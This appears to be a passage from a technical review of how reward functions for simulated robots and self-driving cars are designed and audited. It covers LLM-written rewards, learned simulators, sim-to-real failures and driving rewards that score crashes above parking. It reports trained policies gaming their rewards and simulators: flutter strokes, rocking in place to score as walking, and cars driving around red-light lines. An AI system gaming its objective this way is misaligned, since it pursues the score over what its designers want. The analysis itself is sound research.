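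The method's model of the designer may be its weakest part. It assumes that the designer's errors are unsystematic, but most of the experts in Booth's study made the same mistake of ranking conditions and forgetting that rewards add up. It also assumes that the designer expects a near-optimal agent. If the designer instead tuned the reward to suit one algorithm on short training runs, the method's inference from that choice would be wrong. Booth and colleagues still see their results as support for the general approach, because so many rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others.

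For rewards tuned in simulation, the most serious requirement of inverse reward design is a model of the environment where the agent will work. The Lavaland planner has a map of the test environment that shows the lava. If the cart's engineers ran the worst-case planner in their original simulator, it would predict no broken loads for any policy and still choose to drive the cart fast. Inverse reward design can show that the penalty for damage is uncertain, but the engineers need another way to predict that damage will occur.

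A planner can also be too cautious. If it avoids everything unfamiliar, it will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### Rewards written by language models

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the tuning. They gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked it to write reward functions as code. Their system trains a policy on each of 16 candidates and scores the policies with a fixed measure of task success. It then returns the best reward to the model, with a record of how each term changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. Each run has five rounds, and the system does five runs per task, so it can try up to 400 rewards for each task.

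These rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, even though the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards. But the loop chose its rewards using the same success measure, simulator and algorithm (PPO) as the final comparison. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a success measure may not match what people want. When a person instead described the desired changes in words, a simulated humanoid ran a bit more slowly but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

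The same group then tried the approach on hardware. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), they trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to walk at 2 metres per second. They explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so the loop tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Their remedy was to ask the model for steady, smooth movement, a level torso at a stated height and joints kept within their limits. They also had the model choose what to randomise in the simulator. These are the average speeds on the real robot:

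| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 |
| Model-written, with safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| Model-written, with safety instructions | Human-chosen | 1.35 |
| Model-written, with safety instructions | Model-chosen, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| Human-written | Human-chosen | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instructions probably account for most of the improvement from a robot that couldn't walk to one that could. People who knew what real robots require wrote those instructions into the prompt; the loop had not discovered the need for them. The best of the 16 versions reached 1.83 metres per second, but Ma and colleagues identified it by testing all 16 on the robot. They had no way to pick the best one in simulation, because each version had trained under different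 conditions.

More recent systems still select rewards by simulated results. *Text2Touch* (2025) uses a similar loop to teach a robot hand to handle objects by touch. Full training takes 8 billion steps, too many to repeat for every candidate reward, so the system compares candidates on shorter runs. Knox and colleagues warned about this mismatch in training length. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that took reward terms from public code for four-legged robots and tuned them for its own set-up. But Booth's results suggest that terms that worked well with one set of training choices may do badly with another.

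### Does automation remove the overfitting or speed it up?

An automated loop can try far more rewards than a person. The experts in Booth's study tried 4.1 each on average, compared with Eureka's 400. With so many candidates, simulation optimisation bias affects the choice of reward as well as policy. The first row of the table above may be an example, though it covers only one reward on one robot.

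The broadest evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six automated reward design methods in four sets of simulated tasks. Two of its authors watched recordings of the trained policies and rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally. In simple manipulation tasks, their completion ratings correlated closely with the benchmark scores (0.78). The correlation fell to 0.36 for robots assisting patients and to 0.26 for humanoids. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

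Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers, one hopping backwards and the other rocking in place, earned about as much reward, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward rather than a quirk of training. There were only two raters, and "natural" is a matter of taste for many tasks, but few people would accept rocking in place as walking. The paper predicts that stronger reward-writing models will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

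Automating the judgement as well doesn't yet solve this. In the same study, an AI judge scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people had to spot the problem and produce new recordings. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 AI systems that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. A loop that tries hundreds of rewards can also select those whose results the judge mistakenly scores well.

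There is also evidence that tuning can expose a reward's faults. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for puzzles such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. A common fault was "reward flooding", in which an agent repeatedly collects small bonuses without finishing the puzzle. Their program raises a warning when the shaped reward is high but few runs succeed, and the model then revises its formula. On one puzzle, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%.

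Much of that gain came from telling the model about common faults, not from the diagnosis. When the model had the same guidance for its first attempt, revision showed no reliable benefit in any of six comparisons. The warnings also depend on a trustworthy record of success, which the puzzles provide. They misfired in simulated running tasks, which have no clear finish.

Automated search can also produce improvements that carry over to new tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tuned a reward-writing procedure on four manipulation tasks. That procedure and a close variant then took the top two places across all 21 tasks, and kept them when the researchers excluded the original four. But the ranking used benchmark scores, so it can't show that the resulting behaviour was any closer to what people wanted. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control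 tasks* (2025) identifies the same limit in Eureka, which can refine a reward but cannot determine on its own what counts as good performance.

Automation therefore seems to remove the mistakes that its success measure can detect and to speed up overfitting to everything that measure leaves out. Adding real-world tests to the loop could change this. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design small robots and their control programs to cross obstacles. People build every design that passes in simulation, and the agents use video of the real failures to correct both the robot and the simulator. On the first two levels of difficulty, 73% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real obstacles, and 93% did after the agents had redesigned the failures. However, these agents were designing machines and movements, not reward functions, and crossing an obstacle is easy to judge on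 video. They would still not correct a problem that the camera doesn't show, such as a broken load inside a closed box.

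## What goes wrong on physical robots?

Work on a walking robot ran into a problem similar to the warehouse cart's unbreakable loads, except that the event missing from the simulation was a fall. In other projects, policies learned motions that scored the same in simulation as better ones, or relied on grips and motors that work only in simulation. Engineers often respond by adding terms to the reward. As a result, many rewards for walking robots now consist mostly of terms for things other than walking.

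### Falls that never happen in training

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and the commands sent to its joints. The network repeatedly takes its own predictions as input, and the policy trains on the predicted motion. The Robotic World Model does this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, predicting 100 steps (two seconds) for each policy update.

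In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt this model from its published code and trained it on the only recording its developers had released. The recording holds 200 seconds of steady trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. The model simulates a fall only when a separate network predicts one, and that network had no falls to learn from.

Singh trained policies inside the rebuilt simulators and then tested them in a conventional physics simulation of the robot. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics simulation. A high imagined return did not indicate that a policy would stay upright. In a pilot test, three of these policies had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy trained in the developers' released model had a return of 2.07 but fell in only 10% of its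 episodes. An uncertainty penalty, which the rebuilt simulators lacked, may account for some of the difference in returns.

The missing falls are probably only part of the explanation. The released model also predicted none of the eight falls of the policy trained in it, yet that policy usually stayed up. The policies differed more in how far they went from the training data. By Singh's measure, the failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than those of the developers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. The failed policies had reached regions where the rebuilt simulators predicted high reward and no fall, and where no recorded data could correct either prediction.

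### Penalising uncertainty

One common safeguard is the penalty that Dai and colleagues used, which subtracts reward where a learned simulator's predictions disagree. RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, makes five predictions of each next state, using five output networks called heads. The heads tend to agree about situations that resemble the training data and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. The policy then trains on

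penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

where the disagreement is the standard deviation of the five predictions and λ is a fixed weight.

Singh checked whether disagreement in the released model tracks error. It ranked errors well, with a rank correlation with the true error of 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the disagreement was far too small. If it were a well-calibrated standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would fall within that distance of the prediction, but only 4.6% did.

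The shortfall grows along the run, so developers can't correct it with a single higher λ, as they could if it were constant. To cover 68% of outcomes, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100. One cause is that each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so the heads tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that the released code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, which pulls them together again at each step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

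Adding the penalty to a rebuilt simulator did not fix it. Of two policies trained in a five-headed version, one stood still and the other fell in every episode. The penalty can also be too strong, as Dai and colleagues found. Singh trained another five-headed simulator on 6 million steps of data from the physics simulation. Its heads disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward a policy could get by walking. Over 2,000 updates, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one because the policy learned to end each episode immediately.

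### Better predictions and worse walkers

In this audit, a more accurate simulator often did not produce better walkers. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained each a little further on data from the physics simulation used for testing. All 18 then predicted that physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that mostly failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 extra training steps were enough to cause this failure.

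"Better" here means better over short spans of recorded motion, and only two of the 18 copies beat the original at 100 steps. Error on recorded walking is also a poor guide to error in the odd states that a policy visits while learning. Another possible cause is the uncertainty penalty. The heads disagreed more in most of the copies than in the original, which increased the penalty on walking under the same λ. Singh has not tested this explanation and writes "We do not know" about the cause.

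Singh got better results from a different check, which ran the developers' own policy, already known to walk, inside each copy of the simulator. Ranking the copies by how much the heads disagreed during that run matched their ranking by walker quality with a correlation of about 0.8. The disagreement may only reflect how far each copy had moved from the original. A team building its first simulator also may not have a trusted policy to run.

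The audit also revealed a fault in the reward. An earlier comparison of nine versions of the released model, eight of them compressed, scored policies by the training reward, recalculated from the physics simulation. Policies from the two most damaged versions stood still and ignored every command, so they never fell, and those versions ranked third and fourth by this score. Singh then introduced a walking score that gives almost nothing for standing still.

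These findings come from only one robot and one gait on flat ground. Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, used a hand-built physics model and ran nothing on a real robot. ANYmal can at least walk in that model, since the developers' policy fell in only one of 80 episodes. But Singh also found two design mistakes in the simulators trained on 6 million steps, and even the best policies in the nine-version comparison fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. Formal tests of whether prediction error ranks simulators by how well their policies walk were inconclusive. The audit is good evidence that a policy can look safe in a learned simulator and fall every time elsewhere, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

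### Two strokes with the same thrust

A simulator can also mislead training by treating two different motions as equal. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, built a soft robotic fish with a single motor, which bends the tail from side to side by pulling on a pair of tendons. Simulating the water in detail would have made training too slow. Their simulator instead calculates the force on each part of the body from its velocity at that instant and keeps no record of the wake. For the tail, this amounts to

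v = A × 2πf

thrust ∝ v²

where A is the size of the swing, f is the number of beats per second and v is the resulting speed. A swing of 30 degrees once a second and a swing of 5 degrees six times a second have the same v, so they produce the same simulated thrust. A real fish gets its thrust from large strokes that shed vortices into the water, and this model has no vortices.

The reward function gives the fish a positive reward for approaching a target, a small penalty for large actions and a bonus of 1,000 for arriving within 5 centimetres, but it does not specify a stroke. A policy that commanded the motor angle directly learned the small, fast flutter. Capping the motor's speed did not prevent this, because the policy could reach the same velocity with a smaller swing and a higher frequency. Domain randomisation could not have separated the two strokes either, because although the team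 varied the fluid coefficients by up to 20%, every copy of the simulator still calculated force from velocity alone.

The simulated motor was also much too good. Maloney and colleagues measured the real one only after they had deployed their controller:

| | Motor used in training | Motor as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Position gain (how hard it corrects an error in angle) | 800 | 5.41 |
| Rotor inertia (kg·m²) | 0.001 | 0.0113 |
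| Damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Delay (milliseconds) | 0 | about 14 |
| Typical error in predicting the real shaft angle | 3.6° | 1.0° |

Their remedy was to restrict what the policy could command. It no longer sets the motor angle directly but chooses the parameters of a repeating signal:

motor angle = θ₀ + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ

Here θ₀ is the centre of the swing, which steers the fish, and the a and b values set the size and shape of the stroke. A sixth parameter sets how quickly φ advances, and therefore how fast the tail beats. The team capped this parameter to keep the tail between 1 and 4 beats per second, the range over which they had fitted the fluid model. With the frequency capped, the policy can make the fish swim faster only by making its strokes larger.

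To check this, the team measured the share of the power in the tail's velocity that lay below 4 hertz. In the runs used to fit the fluid model, the share was 92%. In simulation, it was 97% with the restricted controller and only 44% when a policy commanded the motor directly. Filtering the direct commands to smooth them raised the share to 93% while the fish swam forwards, but only to 68% when the gait reversed. On the real fish, the share was 62% with the restricted controller, partly because the team had mistakenly set the ceiling to 6 hertz.

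The restricted controller worked in an outdoor pool without further training, though it came within 5 centimetres of only about half its targets. The motor model was so poor that even this partial success suggests that restricting the motion made the model's errors matter less. But Maloney and colleagues never ran an unrestricted policy on the physical robot fish. They expect the flutter would have failed, but acknowledge that their experiments cannot confirm this.

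### Impossible grips and a flipped nut

Contact and motors are two of the main sources of error for legged robots, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). Most simulators treat contact as rigid, although real surfaces deform. Simulated motors deliver whatever torque a policy commands. Contact matters even more for robots that fit parts together.

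*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) presents a method for training robots and describes what happened when its policies were run on a real arm. An earlier system had set the friction coefficient of the simulated gripper's pads to 100, which keeps an object in place whenever the gripper presses on it, even in a physically implausible grasp. The new system's reward function rewards a finished assembly and subtracts small amounts for abrupt or excessive movement, but it has no term for the quality of the grasp.

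The researchers wanted less friction, but the first policies they trained with low friction learned nothing. They then tried coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on a task of inserting a rod into a hole, and training was stable only at 2. The unrealistically high friction had made the task easier to learn but the resulting policies harder to transfer. In deployment across their tasks, the researchers observed that policies that grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than policies that exploited simulated contact, though this was not a controlled comparison.

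The researchers also changed the real set-up to suit the policies. They covered the polished assembly board with tape because it was too slippery for policies that turned parts by pushing them against it, and because the wrist camera had been picking up the robot's reflection.

In the nut-and-bolt task, one policy repeatedly dropped the nut onto the bolt, flipping it each time, instead of seating it. The reward counted success only if the nut was one particular way up, although the nut is symmetrical and works either way. The researchers speculate that this requirement caused the flipping. After they removed the requirement and adjusted how far each command moved the arm, the new policy completed the task, although much less reliably on hardware than in simulation. Since they made both changes, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing the reward.

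The fault was in the reward formula, not the simulated physics. The reward scored two outcomes differently even though they were equally good for the designers, and the policy may have learned an extra manoeuvre to get the higher score. More accurate contact simulation might have made flipping less rewarding, but it would not have removed the incentive to flip.

Such a preference also causes trouble when the final policy works from camera images, because the camera may not show which way round a symmetrical part is. In a simulated peg-insertion task, an earlier camera-guided policy succeeded about 55% of the time. The researchers trained a new one to imitate a policy that accepted any of eight equivalent orientations, and it succeeded about 98% of the time. They also changed what the imitated policy could observe, so the change in reward again explains only part of the improvement.

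### Correcting the motors

Policies are especially likely to exploit errors in the simulated motors when they are rewarded for athletic feats. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) taught a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to throw a ball, lift weights and pull a sled. They point out that a reward for throwing as far as possible gives a policy much more room to exploit the simulator than a reward for copying a set movement. They call this reward hacking, but in this report's terms it is simulator exploitation, because they did want the robot to throw far.

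The arm's gearing has friction and lag that standard simulators handle badly, and the arm has no sensors to measure torque. The team therefore trained a small network to correct the simulated motors:

1. Send the real arm a variety of torque commands, including regular waves and random noise, and record how its joints move.
2. Replay the same commands in the simulator, with the network adding a corrective torque at each joint.
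3. Reward the network for making the simulated joints match the recorded ones. The network sees only the last tenth of a second of errors in position and velocity.
4. Train the throwing policy in the corrected simulator.

They compared training with the corrective network against five alternatives, using the arm alone on a fixed base. Policies trained in the unmodified simulator, with ordinary domain randomisation, or with a version of it that also adapts during use were unstable, and the unmodified simulator's policy failed to throw the ball. Two other ways of fitting the motors produced throws that looked promising in simulation but transferred less well. The policy trained with the corrective network threw furthest on hardware and had the smallest sim-to-real gap. On the complete robot, the ball went about 20 metres, slightly further than in simulation.

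Despite the accurate motors, two of the arm's links failed during development and a third bent slightly, because the violent movements overloaded the metal. The links could not break in the simulator, and a reward for distance does not favour movements that spare them. The warehouse cart example has the same problem. Fey and colleagues reinforced the arm with aluminium tubing and extra bearings, and suggest that future training could take structural strength into account.

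In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) tested how much the motor model matters by training three policies for a real ANYmal. They used identical rewards and no randomisation of the robot's dynamics, and changed only the simulated motors. The policy trained without a motor model failed to walk forwards, and a safety crane had to catch the robot. The other two policies, each trained with a different model fitted to real motors, walked at about 0.85 metres per second when told to walk at 1. Since all three policies had the same reward, the reward cannot explain the failure.

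### Sorting the terms of a walking reward

Engineers don't always respond to such failures by improving the simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues describe trial-and-error tuning of the reward as a common way to make up for differences seen on the real robot. The results are visible in published rewards. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained the Unitree Go1, the robot from the *DrEureka* experiment, with a reward of 19 terms. Their weights are in brackets, and negative weights are penalties:

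| What the terms do | Terms |
|---|---|
| State the task | Match the commanded speed and direction (5), match the commanded turning rate (5) |
| Shape the gait and posture | Stepping pattern (10), time with feet in the air (5), foot clearance (5), unequal air times (−1), rocking (−2), tilting (−5), departing from the standing pose (−0.75) |
| Make up for costs and risks that the simulator leaves out | Reaching a joint's position limit (−100) or speed limit (−10), thigh contact (−10), calf contact (−1), abrupt changes of command (−1.5), foot slip (−1), joint speed (−0.015), joint torque (−0.0005), joint acceleration (−0.0002), foot force (−0.00002) |

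Only two of the 19 terms describe the robot's task. Some of the others could go in either of the lower rows. For example, a penalty for tilting improves the robot's posture and also gives it a margin of safety on real ground. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz give reasons for several of the penalties in the last row. Some earlier policies had driven joints to their limits for a single time step, and others had scraped the robot's calves along the ground when walking backwards. They penalized foot force to soften each step and reduce the risk of damaging the hardware.

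The weights are a poor guide to importance because the terms have different units. Foot force has the smallest weight, but the formula squares the force. A foot that lands with 100 newtons subtracts 0.2 from the reward, and one that lands with 300 newtons subtracts 1.8, more than a third of the 5 that the robot gets for matching the commanded speed perfectly.

Penalties like these can stand in for a harm that the simulator leaves out only if the simulator calculates something closely related to it. The Go1's simulator doesn't model cracked feet, but it does calculate contact forces, so a penalty on force can stand in for one on damage. The forces may be inaccurate if the simulated contact is too rigid. For the throwing arm, a penalty on stress in the links would have required a simulator that calculates stress.

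Some humanoid robots have reward functions similar to the Go1's. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 task terms for the Booster T1 humanoid, three of which specify the commanded motion. It keeps penalties on torque, energy, foot force and sliding even though its simulator includes the real motors' measured limits. *STEP* (2026), which presents another humanoid controller, also penalises foot impacts, sliding, abrupt commands and any torque above 80% of a motor's limit.

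Bjelonic and colleagues used only four reward terms, for velocity tracking, low energy use, collision avoidance and gentle footfalls. They first recorded about 20 seconds of a suspended robot swinging its legs and fitted the simulated joints to those recordings. They credit the fitted joints for the short list of terms. The method is a little less simple than the four terms suggest, because they also built joint-limit protection into the controller, which weakens any command that would push a joint past its limit.

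Only the first term in this reward directly rewards the commanded motion. The energy term is arguably part of the task too, since a robot that wastes its battery is less useful. But the penalty on footfalls is partly meant to prevent gear wear, which the simulator still lacks after it is fitted to the joints' motion. The fit also left out the battery's limits. When the team trained ANYmal to run, it reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but about 3 on the real robot, because the battery could not supply enough current to go faster.

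## Do rewards for simulated driving ask for safe driving?

As with a walking robot's reward, one can calculate the total a driving reward would give an imagined trip without training anything. Knox and colleagues did this in their 2021 audit of 19 self-driving papers, ten of which they examined closely. Most of the rewards mixed the purpose of driving with hints about how to drive. Most of those they could total gave a higher total to a trip that ended in a crash than to leaving the car parked. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the audit describes early practice. Larger systems from 2025 and 2026 have fixed some of these faults but not all.

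### Hints mixed with the goal

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Some reward functions rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, for changing lanes or for steering at all. The behaviours these encourage are reasonable but sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

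Some methods of shaping are guaranteed not to change which policies are best, but they require the designer to write the true reward separately. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward. One of them, about a racing game, reported that the car failed to take the best line partly because its reward kept it in the middle of the track. Without a separate true reward, it is hard to tell whether a car crashes often because it failed to learn to maximize its reward or because the reward itself was bad.

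### Crash halfway or stay parked?

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of them scored the crash higher. One of the seven was the racing game, where real-world safety matters less. These are the estimated returns for five of the nine:

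| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

The city-driving reward comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, now a widely used driving simulator. The reward gave 1 point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues read it as deducting 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely and 2 points for swerving fully into the other lane. Even with a crash penalty of 400 points, the drive that ended in a crash would have scored higher than leaving the car parked.

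The estimates rest on assumptions about speed and distance, such as a 1-kilometre route where a paper gave no length. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall pattern. One figure in the table corrects an error in their appendix, which prints the crowd-driving crash as −515.71. The appendix's own formula gives about −2,342, and its final result requires that value too.

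### How many kilometres per crash?

Ranking a certain crash below parking is a low bar. A more realistic choice is between parking and sending out a car that completes most trips and crashes on a few. At some crash rate, the expected return from driving equals the return from parking, and Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. Write P, C and S for the returns from parking, crashing halfway and succeeding, and p for the share of trips that succeed. At the indifference point,

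P = pS + (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (P − C) / (S − P)

Each completed trip covers the full route length L, and the crashed trip covers half of it, so

kilometres per crash = L × [(P − C) / (S − P) + ½]

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, completing a 10-kilometre trip scores 100 and crashing halfway scores −100. A car that completes one trip for every crash averages 0, the same as staying parked, and drives 10 + 5 = 15 kilometres per crash. This reward therefore gives a higher score to a car that crashes every 16 kilometres than to one that stays parked.

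When parking scores 0 and the reward grows evenly with distance, the indifference point is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. Here the car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it had earned 50 by the time it crashed, and the penalty must have been 150. That puts the indifference point at 150 / 10, or 15 kilometres per crash. Raising it to 500,000 kilometres would require a penalty of 500,000 × 10, or 5 million.

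The ratio isn't extreme, even though that number looks extreme next to a reward of 100 for a completed trip. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, the same ratio puts the cost of a crash at $500,000. Knox and colleagues suggest writing driving rewards in money for similar reasons. They note that in 2020 the US Department of Transportation already used a figure of $11.6 million per death prevented.

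The break-even calculation works only for rewards that score a crash lower than staying parked, and only two of the nine do. The intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 kilometres per crash and the crowd-driving reward at 1.02. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to estimate the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. That gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The comparison is crude because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, but a factor of about 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

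### Why the rewards looked adequate

All nine rewards scored a completed trip above a crash, and a training run mostly compares one way of driving with another. In these simulators, a crash ends the episode, so the car loses the reward it would have collected on the rest of the trip. Under the highway reward, a crash halfway through lowers the total by 684 points, of which only 10 are the collision penalty and the other 674 are lost reward.

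The loss of future reward deters crashes well at the start of a trip but hardly at all near the end, although a real crash is just as serious there. The highway reward gives 0.5 for overtaking and subtracts 0.25 for changing lanes. Just before the finish, when a crash would lose almost nothing beyond the 10-point penalty, overtaking with one lane change increases the expected reward if the risk of a crash is below 1 in 40.

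This fault is hard to see in a car that still crashes every few kilometres, because any reward that favours fewer crashes will improve its driving. The weight of the crash penalty matters more once the car drives well and its remaining risks are mostly choices, such as whether to overtake or set out in fog. The simulator does register the crash, unlike the warehouse cart's broken loads, but the formula gives it too little weight, so a perfect simulator would not remove this reward gap.

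### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

Engineers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. If a beginner policy crashes every kilometre and earns 10 points per kilometre, any penalty above 10 points makes driving score worse than parking. Training may then teach the policy to stay parked, so the car never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues answer that engineers could start training with a small crash penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. In the example above, a car that drives 100 kilometres per crash still scores better than parking if the penalty is no more than 1,000. With the full penalty of 5 million, it must drive 500,000 kilometres per crash to beat parking. Engineers could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Knox and colleagues did not test either idea, leaving that to later work.

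### Newer rewards

*CaRL* (2025) criticises complicated reward shaping and reports that the PPO algorithm fails to optimise a popular shaped driving reward when it learns from larger batches of data. It proposes a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes, with violations either ending the episode or scaling that reward down. This removes most of the shaping. But under a reward of this type, a crash scores lower than parking only if it also carries a penalty larger than the reward the car has already earned.

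Other groups have increased the amount of practice instead. In self-play, copies of one policy control all or most of the vehicles on the simulated road and learn from one another. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. The largest policies drove 1.6 billion kilometres in it in under ten days. Even at one crash per 500,000 kilometres, that distance would include 3,200 crashes to learn from.

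Gigaflow's reward has terms for reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, red lights and time. The program draws the weights at random for each vehicle and gives them to the policy as input, so a single network learns both reckless and careful driving. Engineers can then choose the careful settings for a test. The reward still includes shaping terms, however. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the speed term makes early training faster and helps prevent gridlock, reasons that concern learning and traffic flow rather than what a passenger wants.

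The red-light penalty in this reward works only because the simulator keeps red lights short. Training discounts later rewards, so waiting at a red light reduces the value of reaching the goal. If the wait were long enough, running the light would earn more reward despite the penalty, so the team limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. They report that the policy also waits at much longer lights in other simulators, even though the reward formula could favour running them. This suggests that it learned to stop at red rather than weigh the delay against the penalty.

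### The same arithmetic in 2026

Two systems modelled on Gigaflow have rewards simple enough to check by hand. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, train a policy by self-play and then teach a second policy, which sees only camera-like images, to imitate it. In their most careful setting, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 point, and the penalty for a collision is 3 points plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to use the policy on a real car. Their policy gains 0.25 points for each waypoint, roughly every five seconds of driving. The collision penalty, at its highest setting, is 1 point plus 0.1 for each metre per second.

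These are rough returns for smooth trips, including the small shaping terms:

| | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues (200 m at 36 km/h) | 0.0 | −4.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 km per crash |
| Sisask and colleagues (560 m at 50 km/h) | 0.1 | −1.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 km per crash |

On these short trips, both rewards score a crash lower than staying parked, which most of the older rewards did not. But their indifference points are still under a kilometre, about the same as for the crowd-driving reward from the audit. In the Tartu reward, a crash at 50 kilometres per hour subtracts 2.4 points, which the car can regain in under a minute. On a 2-kilometre route, a crash halfway would again score higher than staying parked.

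Yet Gigaflow's policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, with careful settings for every vehicle and less random disturbance than in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, or as little as 24,800 in a study of San Francisco. Those human figures come from real roads, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would do there. The simulated result does show that a reward of this general kind can produce a policy that rarely crashes in simulation.

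This is probably because vehicles usually lose very little progress by avoiding a crash, so even a small penalty is enough. Sisask and colleagues found some support for this when they compared vehicles with different reward weights. Vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but above a quarter of the maximum, raising the penalty made no visible difference. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle.

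An indifference point is the highest crash risk worth taking under the reward when safety and progress conflict. It is a poor predictor of how often a trained car will crash. A low crash rate in simulation doesn't show that this level of risk is acceptable, because the simulator may contain few such conflicts.

### Missing traffic rules

The Tartu policies also broke rules that their reward described badly or not at all. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and the reward penalises a car for touching it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. They think the rest occurred because CARLA also counts it as a violation when a car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection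 as the light turns red. Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights with what appears to be a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

The researchers had left out any penalty for passing a stop sign because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In 117 recorded stop-sign violations, the car usually had nobody to give way to, but in 14% its failure to stop created a dangerous situation. The team then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop or yield line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one case.

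Self-play makes this sort of fault easy to miss because two copies of the same policy can avoid each other by any convention they share, even one that contradicts the traffic code. A human on the side road would expect to wait, and a human behind the car on the main road would not expect it to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people for this reason. Gigaflow's training includes some drivers that brake without warning or fail to see other vehicles, which should make the policy less dependent on cooperation. However, these drivers are still modified copies of the same policy.

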